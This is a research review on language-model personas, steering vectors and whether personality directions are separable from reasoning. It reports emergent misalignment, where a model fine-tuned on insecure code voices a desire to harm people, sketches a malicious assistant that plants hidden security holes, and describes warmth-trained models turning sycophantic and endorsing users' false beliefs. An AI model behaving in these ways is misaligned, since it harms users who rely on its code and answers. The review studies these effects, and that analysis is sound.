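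This is encouraging for anyone who wants to control a model's character without making it less capable. But Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and minimum values, so new tests might show a small loss. They also turned off Qwen's thinking mode, and none of the three models had reasoning training, so we don't know how capping would affect a long chain of reasoning.

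### Does post-training select a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why an assistant's character would resemble a place on a map of characters. To predict text written by and about people, a base model has to learn to simulate many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. The researchers say others had the idea first.

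Stated formally, the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the example pairs an input $x$ with an answer $y$, then

$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{character})\,P(\text{character})$$

Suppose a model starts with a 98 percent probability that the Assistant is an honest programmer and a 2 percent probability that it is a malicious one. The honest programmer would put a hidden security hole in 1 percent of answers, and the malicious one in 50 percent. After one example with a hidden security hole, the weights are 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 for the honest programmer and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 for the malicious one, so the malicious programmer is now slightly more likely. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have written it, and the probabilities would barely have changed.

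These numbers are invented, but real models behave in a similar way. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code, its answers began to express a desire to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when they used the same code with prompts that asked for insecure code. Another model was trained to use archaic names for birds. Its answers to other questions then read as if they were written in the 19th century, and one said that the United States had 38 states.

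Marks and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, so the training that causes the misalignment seems to strengthen an existing representation rather than create a new one. This resembles the argument that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has.

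The account has limits. Marks and colleagues accept that the Assistant may not be one consistent character and that post-training may teach new abilities. Some features appear only after post-training, though in one study these were less than 1 percent of the total. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could make models depend less on characters from their original training data.

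The most important open question for separating personality from reasoning is whether a model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking. Marks and colleagues say this is unclear. If it does, reasoning style is partly the character's behavior, and changing the character should change the reasoning. If the chain of thought is more like scratch work that helps the model produce the Assistant's answer, personality and reasoning could be much more independent.

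### Does it help to talk about characters?

A sceptic could accept all of these measurements and still doubt that there is a character. Training on insecure code moves the activations along some direction and changes the model's answers, and calling the result "a malicious persona" may add nothing to that description. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) calls the denial that such characters exist "illusionism about characters" and argues against it because attributing beliefs and desires to a character lets us predict a conversation efficiently, which lower-level descriptions don't.

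The insecure code experiment gives some support to this reply. Someone who thought about what sort of person would write that code, and not just about how training moves activations, could have guessed without running the experiment that asking for the code openly would remove the effect. But a character can be useful for predicting behaviour without corresponding to a single thing inside the model, and some behaviour doesn't fit the character. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it said yes in its reasoning, said no in its answer and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to simulate a coherent character and failed. That may be right, but an account that can explain both consistent and inconsistent behaviour this way is hard to refute.

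*Fictionalism about Personas* takes a middle position, treating personas as fictional characters that the model generates. It recommends that researchers distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters. This distinction affects how we interpret persona vectors, because high activation along the "evil" vector might mean that the assistant is about to do harm, or that a harmless assistant is writing dialogue for a villain.

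Some tendencies do seem to extend beyond the Assistant character. In one of Marks and colleagues' experiments, a user says that a coin flip will decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it avoids. The model then has to complete the user's sentence announcing the result. It chose the outcome that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent of the time, while the base model was usually close to even. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected a sentence spoken by the user.

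### Reading a trait is easier than steering it

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that persona vectors shape behaviour across most contexts, and that only a stable, recognisable profile should count as a persona. Frising and Balcells' results are a problem for the first claim. They had Llama 3.3 70B complete a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then gave the model a description of each character, recorded its activations as it answered general questions, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

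The five directions were nearly orthogonal and worked well as probes. Each one clearly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with a high level of its trait from those they associate with a low level, particularly in the middle and later layers.

Steering was less successful. When the model had to pick five statements about itself from a list of ten, steering along the extraversion direction could shift its choices from "I don't talk a lot" to "I am the life of the party". When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength the researchers tried. In open-ended answers, they saw little change even without such a description, though they judged this by reading the answers rather than scoring them.

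One reason may be that a direction that predicts a trait well isn't always good for changing it. Suppose extraversion raises only the first number in a two-number activation, while the topic of conversation raises or lowers both numbers equally. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of topic, so the best direction for reading extraversion is (1, −1). But adding that direction also lowers the second number, which extraversion doesn't do. The difference between the mean activations for high and low extraversion, over matched topics, would give (1, 0) instead.

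The method of steering may matter too. Frising and Balcells added their vectors only at the last token of the prompt, while Lu and colleagues steered at every token. Their steering reduced harmful answers even when the prompt assigned the model a harmful character, so a description in the prompt doesn't always override steering. The personality adapters trained on the Big Five, which change the weights, also had much stronger effects on questionnaire scores.

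### Do personality questionnaires predict behaviour?

But those questionnaire scores may not mean much. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-trained models standard questionnaires and then tested their behaviour. One task measured risk-taking by how many cards a model chose to turn over when some carried penalties. Others measured stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy.

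Only about 24 percent of the associations between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent matched the direction psychologists find in humans, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had little or no consistent effect on whether it gave in to a user's opinion.

Instruction training had made the models' questionnaire answers more consistent, but that doesn't guarantee that they will behave consistently. Larger models did somewhat better. For the largest Qwen model, 82 percent of the associations went in the same direction as in humans, although the results for GPT-4o (68 percent) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64 percent) were not clearly better than chance.

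These results are stronger evidence against the questionnaires than against the existence of personality. A model could have stable habits that don't go together the way they do in people. For instance, it might be cautious when gambling but also prone to flattery. But the results weaken evidence that depends on self-description, including the high correlations that Sun and colleagues reported between the strength of their personality vectors and interview scores. The evidence for persona vectors and the Assistant Axis is less affected because it comes largely from what the models wrote in response to other questions and requests. Han and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, so it is unknown whether a model that thinks at length before acting behaves more like its description of itself.

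## Do personality directions lie apart from reasoning directions?

Researchers have found directions for reasoning habits such as backtracking and for personality traits such as extraversion. *The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) makes the most direct claim about how the two relate, describing personality representations as "largely orthogonal to reasoning vectors", but Wang didn't measure a reasoning vector. Even if the two were orthogonal, that wouldn't show they are independent, so changing a model's character might still affect how it reasons.

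### How the Soul Engine works

Wang's system, the Soul Engine, includes an encoder that reads a few of a character's sentences and estimates their Big Five scores. It is built on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with 24 layers and activations of 896 numbers. Each training example joins three random sentences from one character's text. Because the combination keeps changing, the encoder has to learn the character's general style and can't just associate the Joker with the word "Batman". Another language model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, read each character's profile and supplied the trait scores, from 0 to 1, that were treated as correct.

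The encoder passes the model's final activation to two small networks. One produces 256 numbers that identify the character, and the other is a linear map that produces the five trait scores. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(a_i,p_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(a_i,a_j)/\tau)}}_{\text{identity}} \;+\; \lambda_1\underbrace{\lVert \hat{y}-y\rVert^2}_{\text{trait scores}} \;+\; \lambda_2\underbrace{\lVert W^{\top}W-I\rVert_F^2}_{\text{orthogonality}}$$

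In the first part, $a_i$ and $p_i$ are identity vectors for two passages from the same character, and the $a_j$ come from the passages in the same training batch. This part pulls vectors from the same character together and pushes those from different characters apart, and $\tau$ sets how sharply. The second part penalises errors in the predicted trait scores $\hat{y}$. In the third, the columns of $W$ are the five vectors that the encoder uses to score the traits. $W^{\top}W$ is the 5 × 5 table of their dot products, and the penalty is zero when each vector has length 1 and all five are at right angles to each other.

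For steering, Wang uses the difference of means between a target character, such as a villain, and a neutral one.

### What did Wang measure?

The orthogonality penalty applies only among the five trait vectors. It pushes the openness vector towards being orthogonal to the neuroticism vector, for example, but it doesn't involve reasoning. Because the penalty encourages orthogonality, finding that the trait vectors are orthogonal after training wouldn't tell us how the original model represents personality. The penalty doesn't constrain the steering vectors either, because they are differences between whole activations and don't have to be combinations of the five trait vectors.

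The main evidence for separation is a t-SNE plot of 1,000 character embeddings, coloured by openness. t-SNE draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together where possible. It doesn't preserve angles, so it can't show that two directions are orthogonal. Characters with similar openness scores appear near each other, but we would expect this from an encoder trained to predict openness. The plot also includes no reasoning vectors to compare with the character embeddings.

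Wang also says that steering caused "negligible degradation in general intelligence benchmarks", but the paper gives no benchmark scores. Its steering experiment compares how villainous the text is with how coherent it is. A steered model could do well on both and still make more arithmetic mistakes.

The encoder's reported accuracy of about 99 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. The paper derives it from a mean squared error of 0.0113, whose square root is about 0.11, so a typical prediction misses by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. How good that is depends on how much the characters' scores vary, which the paper doesn't report. If their standard deviation were 0.15, always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of 0.0225, and the encoder would only have halved it. The target scores also come from another language model, Doubao, so the encoder has learned to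 match Doubao's ratings of each character.

The paper also has some inconsistencies. The abstract describes the base model as frozen, but Wang trained its last four layers. Wang reports that personality emerges in layers 18 to 24, but steering worked best at layers 14 to 16. Wang acknowledges that a model with half a billion parameters may not represent much larger ones. The experiments don't show where reasoning is in the model, but they do suggest that a small model's activations can be used to estimate a character's traits, and that steering can make the model more villainous without making its text incoherent.

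### Why a right angle wouldn't settle the question

Suppose Wang had compared the villain vector with a backtracking vector and found a cosine of 0.03. That is about what chance would produce, since the average absolute cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.027 when $d$ is 896. The two vectors could still affect the same behavior. Cheng and colleagues' commitment and confidence vectors were about as close to orthogonal, and both changed how often models backtracked.

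The cosine also depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors. In its last step, a model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation by that token's vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes how to rewrite the activations and token vectors in new coordinates without changing these products.

For example, if the activation is (2, 3) and a token's vector is (4, 1), the score is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. If we replace every activation $(x, y)$ with $(x + y, y)$ and every token vector $(a, b)$ with $(a, b - a)$, the activation becomes (5, 3), the token's vector becomes (4, −3), and the score is still 5 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 11. A reasoning direction of (1, 0) stays the same, but a warmth direction of (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71, although the model makes exactly the same predictions.

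Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product" that adjusts for how the token vectors vary. In the form given by *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), it is equivalent to

$$\langle x, y\rangle_C = x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}y$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the token vectors over the vocabulary. Under this inner product, concepts that are causally separable, meaning that each can change without the other, should be orthogonal. However, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes causal separability as an assumption of the theory. It can't also be the conclusion. The assumption seems reasonable for warmth and backtracking, since a text can have either without the other, but it's hard to imagine a careful character who never checks anything.

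*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, under idealised conditions, certain vector differences for two separate concepts are orthogonal. But the proof assumes that the concepts are separate, so it can't show whether personality and reasoning are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same after a change of coordinates. Anyone claiming that personality is orthogonal to reasoning therefore needs to specify which changes of coordinates are allowed.

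Another problem is that a small push in some directions has no effect on a model's output, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding such a direction to a steering vector therefore changes its angles with other vectors but not its effect. Suppose activations have three numbers and the third has no effect on the later layers. The vectors (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −0.2) then have the same effect, even though they are orthogonal (1 × 1 + 5 × (−0.2) = 0).

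The experiments supporting this argument are less convincing than the mathematics. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. The trait scores changed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. But the added vectors had length 1, so if the steering vectors were much longer, we would expect only a small change anyway.

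They also compared steering vectors made by two different methods. Two vectors for sentiment in Llama had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects. That is strange if both vectors control sentiment, and two vectors that did nothing would also have passed the test for similar effects.

### How an orthogonal vector can weaken reasoning

Even if personality and reasoning have different directions with different effects, changing one can affect the other because later layers aren't linear. Transformers usually rescale an activation to a standard length before the next layer uses it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a component of 3 along a reasoning direction. Rescaling the activation to length 1 reduces that component to 0.30.

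Now add a persona vector of length 10 that is orthogonal to the whole activation and to the reasoning direction. The reasoning component is still 3, but the activation is longer:

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{10^2+10^2}} \approx \frac{3}{14.1} \approx 0.21$$

The next layer therefore gets a reasoning signal that is 29 percent weaker, even though the persona vector has no component along the reasoning direction. With a persona vector of length 1, the signal would fall only from 0.300 to 0.299. A small change of personality might barely affect reasoning, while a large one might interfere with it.

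*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that knowing two directions are orthogonal isn't enough to tell whether an activation's projections onto them are statistically independent. For instance, if all activations have length 1, an activation with a projection of 0.9 onto the reasoning direction can have a projection of at most about 0.44 onto an orthogonal warmth direction.

### Orthogonal traits that still change together

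Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, made a vector for each Big Five trait in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and found that the vectors overlapped substantially. They then tested the effects of several methods for removing the overlap, the strictest of which made all five vectors exactly orthogonal.

GPT-4o-mini rated the steered models on each trait from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama, where each number is the rating after steering the trait up minus the rating after steering it down:

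| Trait steered | Original vectors: intended effect | Original vectors: largest side effect | Orthogonal vectors: intended effect | Orthogonal vectors: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
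| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Making the vectors orthogonal reduced the largest side effect only from an average of 3.1 points to 2.9, which is almost as large as the intended effect. In Ministral, it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. This matches the earlier result in *Behavioral Couplings*.

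Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering any one trait moves the model along a broader social axis. Raising openness, for example, also raises agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and lowers neuroticism. Some of this pattern may come from the rater, GPT-4o-mini. If it tends to rate any pleasant text as both agreeable and calm, the scores will change together even if the model's traits are more separate than they appear.

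Orthogonality also made the steered text less fluent than in the group's earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), where strict orthogonality had instead made steering much weaker. The proposed explanation in both papers is that removing the overlap also removes something the model needs to respond well to steering.

By contrast, the Big Five directions that Frising and Balcells found with regression were nearly orthogonal to each other. Regression can cancel out features that several traits share, whereas a difference of means tends to keep them. Whether personality traits look orthogonal therefore depends partly on how researchers compute the vectors.

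Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that adjusting several traits at once by adding their vectors together fails because the vectors interfere with each other. They propose making the vectors orthogonal in sequence. Bhandari and colleagues' results give developers reason to check for side effects on other traits even after a step like this.

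### Training a model to use orthogonal features

Orthogonality may be more useful if the model is trained to work with it. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the overlap between its 65,536 features. They inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, fixed the directions of the features, and trained the model on mathematics problems with the autoencoder in place.

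Miller and colleagues tested whether they could change one feature without disturbing the rest of a solution. One problem asks how many pages Mike writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week. When they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman instead and still got the right answer, 624. They report that the orthogonality penalty made changes like this more isolated while preserving the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

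Miller and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear model, the upper limit on the unintended effects of changing a feature shrinks as the features overlap less. This doesn't contradict Bhandari and colleagues, who adjusted the vectors without changing the model, whereas Miller and colleagues' model could adapt to the new features.

So developers might be able to build a model in which reasoning and personality are easier to change separately, even if this isn't true of current models. But the experiment used first names, which usually shouldn't affect how anyone solves a word problem. Caution would be a much harder test, because it could affect both the tone of a solution and whether the model checks it.

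### Could an algorithm find the separate parts by itself?

An algorithm could also look for separate factors in the data without labels for reasoning or personality. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can separate the factors in arbitrary data this way without extra assumptions.

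Their theorem concerns data produced by $d$ hidden factors, where $d$ is at least 2 and the factors are independent:

$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i)$$

A representation is disentangled if changing one hidden factor changes only one factor in the representation. Locatello and colleagues showed that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but

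$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. Each new factor then depends on all the old ones. Because $f$ is one-to-one, either set of factors could have produced exactly the same data. A method that sees only the data can't tell which set is the real one, and any representation that disentangles one set must entangle the other.

For example, suppose texts differ in how much checking they contain, $z_1$, and how warm they are, $z_2$. Both follow a standard bell curve and they are independent. Now define two new factors:

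$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These two factors are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Among texts with lots of checking, the first is high for warm ones and the second for cold ones. The factors in each pair are at right angles, and both pairs describe the texts equally well, so an algorithm that looks only for independence or orthogonality could return this pair instead of checking and warmth.

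Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to disentangle factors. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

Separation may still be possible in practice. Real data may have structure that helps, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the right built-in assumptions about models and data may be enough. Researchers can also use labels to tell the method what to look for, as they do when they compare passages with and without backtracking.

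Wang's encoder was trained with labels for personality but not for reasoning, so its training gave it no way to separate the two. Methods that don't use labels, such as sparse autoencoders, can find useful categories, but these may not match our distinction between reasoning and personality. Venhoff and colleagues' "Metacognitive Markers" category, for example, may combine the two.

### Tracing a persona's influence on an answer

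Researchers can trace how a persona affects an answer inside the model instead of comparing directions. Poonia and Jain (2025) did this in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* by copying activations from one run of a model into another. They asked models to answer MMLU questions as different kinds of student, such as a "good student", a "bad student" or an "Asian student". The prompts for any two of the 16 personas differed by only one token.

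For each pair of personas, the researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly as the first persona and incorrectly as the second. They then reran the second persona's prompt, replacing the output of one part of the model with that part's output from the first persona's run. If this raised the correct answer's score relative to the average score of the four options, that part carried some of the persona's influence.

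In Llama 3.2 1B, the largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 1 to 3, which process each token separately, and the attention in layers 9 to 11, which moves information between tokens. Patching the first MLP only at the persona word worked almost as well as patching it at every token. The early MLPs affected the answer only through later layers.

Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs develop a richer representation of the persona, which the middle attention layers then use to influence the answer. They found similar effects in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a small Qwen model, although Qwen also had large effects in other layers.

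This is causal evidence that persona information can reach the part of the computation that chooses an answer. But the researchers studied only questions where the persona changed the answer, and its overall effect was tiny, with an average difference of 0.27 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer between negatively and positively described students. The importance of the first MLP is also not very surprising, because the prompts differ only in the persona word.

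The experiment also provides little evidence about reasoning style, because the models answered with a single letter. "Bad student" describes ability as much as personality, so a model that answers wrongly might just be playing the role well. A better test would be to give a thinking model a "warm" or "curt" persona and measure how patching changes the probability that it backtracks.

### When "thinking" is a personality trait

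Some theories of personality include ways of thinking, which makes the line between personality and reasoning harder to define. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one such theory, based on the work of the psychologist Carl Jung. The theory has four functions (thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition), each with an introverted and an extroverted form. The authors acknowledge that it is controversial and has little scientific support compared with the Big Five, and they use it only as a set of labels.

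They generated self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters and had three models answer a questionnaire as each one. For each function, they made a difference-of-means vector from the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters. Steering with these vectors changed the models' questionnaire scores on all eight functions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score for introverted thinking was 88 out of 100 without steering and ranged from 73 to 92 with it.

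When the researchers projected the vectors onto two dimensions, the thinking vectors pointed away from the feeling vectors in all three models. This might mean that making a model more logical also tends to make it less attentive to people's feelings. But the questionnaire may cause some of this opposition, because a model loses points for extroverted feeling if it agrees that it becomes "coldly critical" under stress.

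Thinking and feeling can still go together. Zai and colleagues made another vector from characters with high combined scores for introverted thinking and extroverted feeling. In Llama, the best approximation was 0.76 times the thinking vector plus 0.53 times the feeling vector. The part left over had a length of 0.38, compared with 1 for the whole vector, so the two functions accounted for about 86 percent of its squared length:

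$$1 - 0.38^2 \approx 0.86$$

The average leftover length across all twelve combinations was also 0.38 in Llama. It rose to 0.77 when the researchers approximated a combined vector using two unrelated functions, and to 1.00 for random vectors. Even unrelated functions therefore accounted for about 41% of a combined vector's squared length (1 − 0.77²), so these personality directions seem to share a common component, as Bhandari and colleagues' Big Five vectors do.

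Zai and colleagues measured only how the models described themselves. Han and colleagues found that such descriptions can be a poor guide to behaviour, so we don't know whether a model steered towards "thinking" would check its work more often or solve more problems. To find out, researchers could apply the thinking vectors to a model that writes long reasoning traces, then count its checks and score its answers.

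The result would probably depend on the trait. It makes sense to ask whether a model can become warmer or funnier without changing how it checks its work. But a trait like conscientiousness includes checking by definition, so no choice of directions could make it completely independent of checking.

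## Does changing a model's personality change how well it reasons?

Careful reasoning is part of the definition of conscientiousness but not of most other traits, so researchers have to test whether those traits affect reasoning. They can change a model's personality and compare its scores on problems before and after. Some scores usually change, but that alone doesn't show that the trait affects reasoning. A friendlier model might solve a problem just as well but be less willing to tell the user they got it wrong. The method used to change the personality might also have damaged the model.

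### Steering the Big Five

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* tested eight instruction-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers steered individual neurons instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer's MLP computes before adding its output to the stream. The researchers compared how often each neuron was active on texts showing a high level of a trait and on texts showing a low level, and kept the neurons with a large difference. To raise extraversion, for example, they changed each neuron $i$ on the high-extraversion side to

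$$h'_i = h_i + \alpha\, h_{\text{ref}}$$

and suppressed the neurons on the low-extraversion side. Here $h_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The experiment compared each unsteered model with ten steered versions, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait, using the same questions. The models always chose the most probable token, so random word choice couldn't affect the comparison.

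Scores on two benchmarks changed consistently in the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All ten personality settings raised the average score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. All ten lowered the average score on BigBenchHard, and low extraversion lowered it by 39.5 points.

The results for GPQA's science questions and for MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, were less consistent. On average, about 75 percent of the models changed in the same direction as the group's mean. That is not much better than chance, since four unrelated random effects would have the same direction as their own mean about two thirds of the time.

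To compare the traits, the researchers subtracted each model's score at the low end of a trait from its score at the high end:

| Trait | Average size of the gap (points) | Average gap, high minus low | Cases matching the average direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 11.96 | +11.17 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | 11.70 | +10.42 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | 8.06 | +6.50 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 6.31 | +5.82 | 88.1% |
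| Neuroticism | 4.00 | −1.86 | 57.1% |

Neuroticism is the only trait for which the low setting did better on average, but 57.1 percent is close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Surprisingly, conscientiousness mattered less than extraversion, even though it should have the most to do with checking one's work.

The researchers report that 14 of 19 comparisons matched the relationships between personality and thinking that psychologists find in humans. Coin flips would do that well about 3 percent of the time, so this is mild evidence of a real pattern. However, the paper also says that high openness beat low openness on seven of eight benchmarks, even though it used only six.

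### How much of the effect comes from the trait?

High and low extraversion are opposites, so it's strange that both made the models worse at BigBenchHard. One way to look at this is to split the effects of the two settings into a part they share and a part that depends on the trait:

$$\text{shared} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{high}} + \Delta_{\text{low}}}{2}, \qquad \text{trait} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{high}} - \Delta_{\text{low}}}{2}$$

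If high extraversion lowers a score by 20 points and low extraversion lowers it by 30, the shared effect is the average, a loss of 25 points, and the trait effect is the 5 points by which each setting differs from that average. Most of the loss therefore comes from something the two settings have in common.

The published ranges are enough to roughly separate the shared part from the trait part for IFEval. Every setting raised the average by 10.9 to 15.1 points, so the shared part is at least 10.9 points for every trait, and the trait part is at most 2.1. Steering these neurons improved the score by a similar amount whichever personality the researchers chose, perhaps by changing the format or length of the answers.

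The loss on BigBenchHard may also come mostly from general damage to the models. The four models averaged 61.8 percent without steering, so a loss of 39.5 points leaves about 22 percent. A drop that large suggests the models often failed to give a usable answer, which has little to do with how an introvert would reason.

Both extremes of a real trait can be harmful, so a shared effect isn't always damage. For example, someone who never checks their work and someone who can't stop checking it may both do badly in an exam. The trait part could also include damage, if steering towards the low end disturbs more neurons than steering towards the high end. That might explain why the high setting did better for four of the five traits.

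The researchers don't describe a control that raised and suppressed the same number of randomly chosen neurons by similar amounts, so they can't rule out these possibilities. They argue that any change in scores must come from the persona because the questions and settings were otherwise identical. But that shows only that the steering caused the change, and the steering may have altered more than the persona.

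Model size also mattered. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on BigBenchHard and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion. The researchers suggest that personality affects reasoning less in larger models. However, the same steering strength might simply disturb a larger model less. Comparing the models at strengths that change their personality scores equally would help distinguish these explanations.

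### Personality changes caused by life events

A developer can also change a model's questionnaire answers by describing a situation to it. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models that they were in a place, such as a bar or a vehicle, and going through a life event, such as a divorce or losing a job. The models took a Big Five questionnaire before and after. When GPT-4o-mini's prompt mentioned a divorce, its neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion score fell by 10.3, on scales with a maximum of 60.

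The prompt encouraged these changes. It instructed the model to immerse itself in the situation, stated that the place and event might influence its reactions, and listed the model's earlier scores. The models may simply have been acting as the prompt suggested.

Yu and colleagues tested whether such changes affect reasoning in GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They chose the situations that changed each of the model's traits most, then gave it exam questions from AGIEval in those situations. They conclude that greater openness improved reasoning, that lower conscientiousness often went with worse results on structured analytical tasks, and that higher neuroticism was consistently harmful.

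The paper's results support little of this. Scores on the LSAT's analytical reasoning questions were lower in the three situations that lowered conscientiousness most, at 17.4, 15.6 and 12.0 percent compared with 17.8 percent by default. But these questions have five options, so guessing would get about 20 percent. The model did no better than guessing even by default, so a small drop in its score is not evidence that it reasoned worse.

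Average accuracy across all seven tests was higher than the default in every situation, including the three that raised neuroticism most. One of the paper's main findings is that stressful situations such as divorce and unemployment tend to improve reasoning, which contradicts its discussion of neuroticism.

The improvement may come from the choice of questions. The scores in the special situations look like they come from sets of about 50 questions (12.0 percent, for example, is 6 out of 50). The default score of 17.83 percent doesn't match a whole number of correct answers out of 50, but would fit a larger set, such as 41 out of 230. If the smaller sets happened to be easier, scores would rise in every special situation. That fits the SAT mathematics results, where the model scored exactly 98 percent in every special situation and 95.9 percent by default.

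The paper also reports the same runs under several traits. A prompt about being in a vehicle during a divorce lowered conscientiousness and agreeableness and raised neuroticism, so identical scores are listed under all three. Even if that prompt had clearly made the model worse, we couldn't tell which trait was responsible, or whether any trait was, since a prompt about a divorce might just distract a model from a logic puzzle.

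### Do warmer models make more mistakes?

The best evidence that a personality trait affects accuracy concerns warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and GPT-4o. The training data came from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o rewrote the replies to sound like a close, supportive friend while keeping the facts the same.

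To check that the training worked, the researchers measured how much more probable a model's text was after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". They also had people rate the answers. Warmth increased mostly during the first two passes through the data, so they used the models from that point.

They then asked questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical cases) and a set about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. In some versions, the user also expressed an emotion or stated a false belief. These are the extra errors that warm models made compared with the original models:

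| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The larger figures must come from particular models, tasks or kinds of message.

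The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) includes an example in which the warm Mistral model was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The model apologised for an earlier mix-up, agreed with a correction that doesn't appear in the question, and named John Swinney. The right answer is Alex Salmond. Researchers saw a similar false apology after training an adapter meant to leave personality unchanged, so a habit like this doesn't necessarily come from warmth.

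### What the controls rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations, including a general loss of capability. The warm models scored close to the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

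In the most important control, the researchers trained three of the models in the opposite style, on the same replies rewritten by GPT-4o to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. After this cold training, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. If fine-tuning on these conversations were enough to cause the errors, the cold models should have made more of them too.

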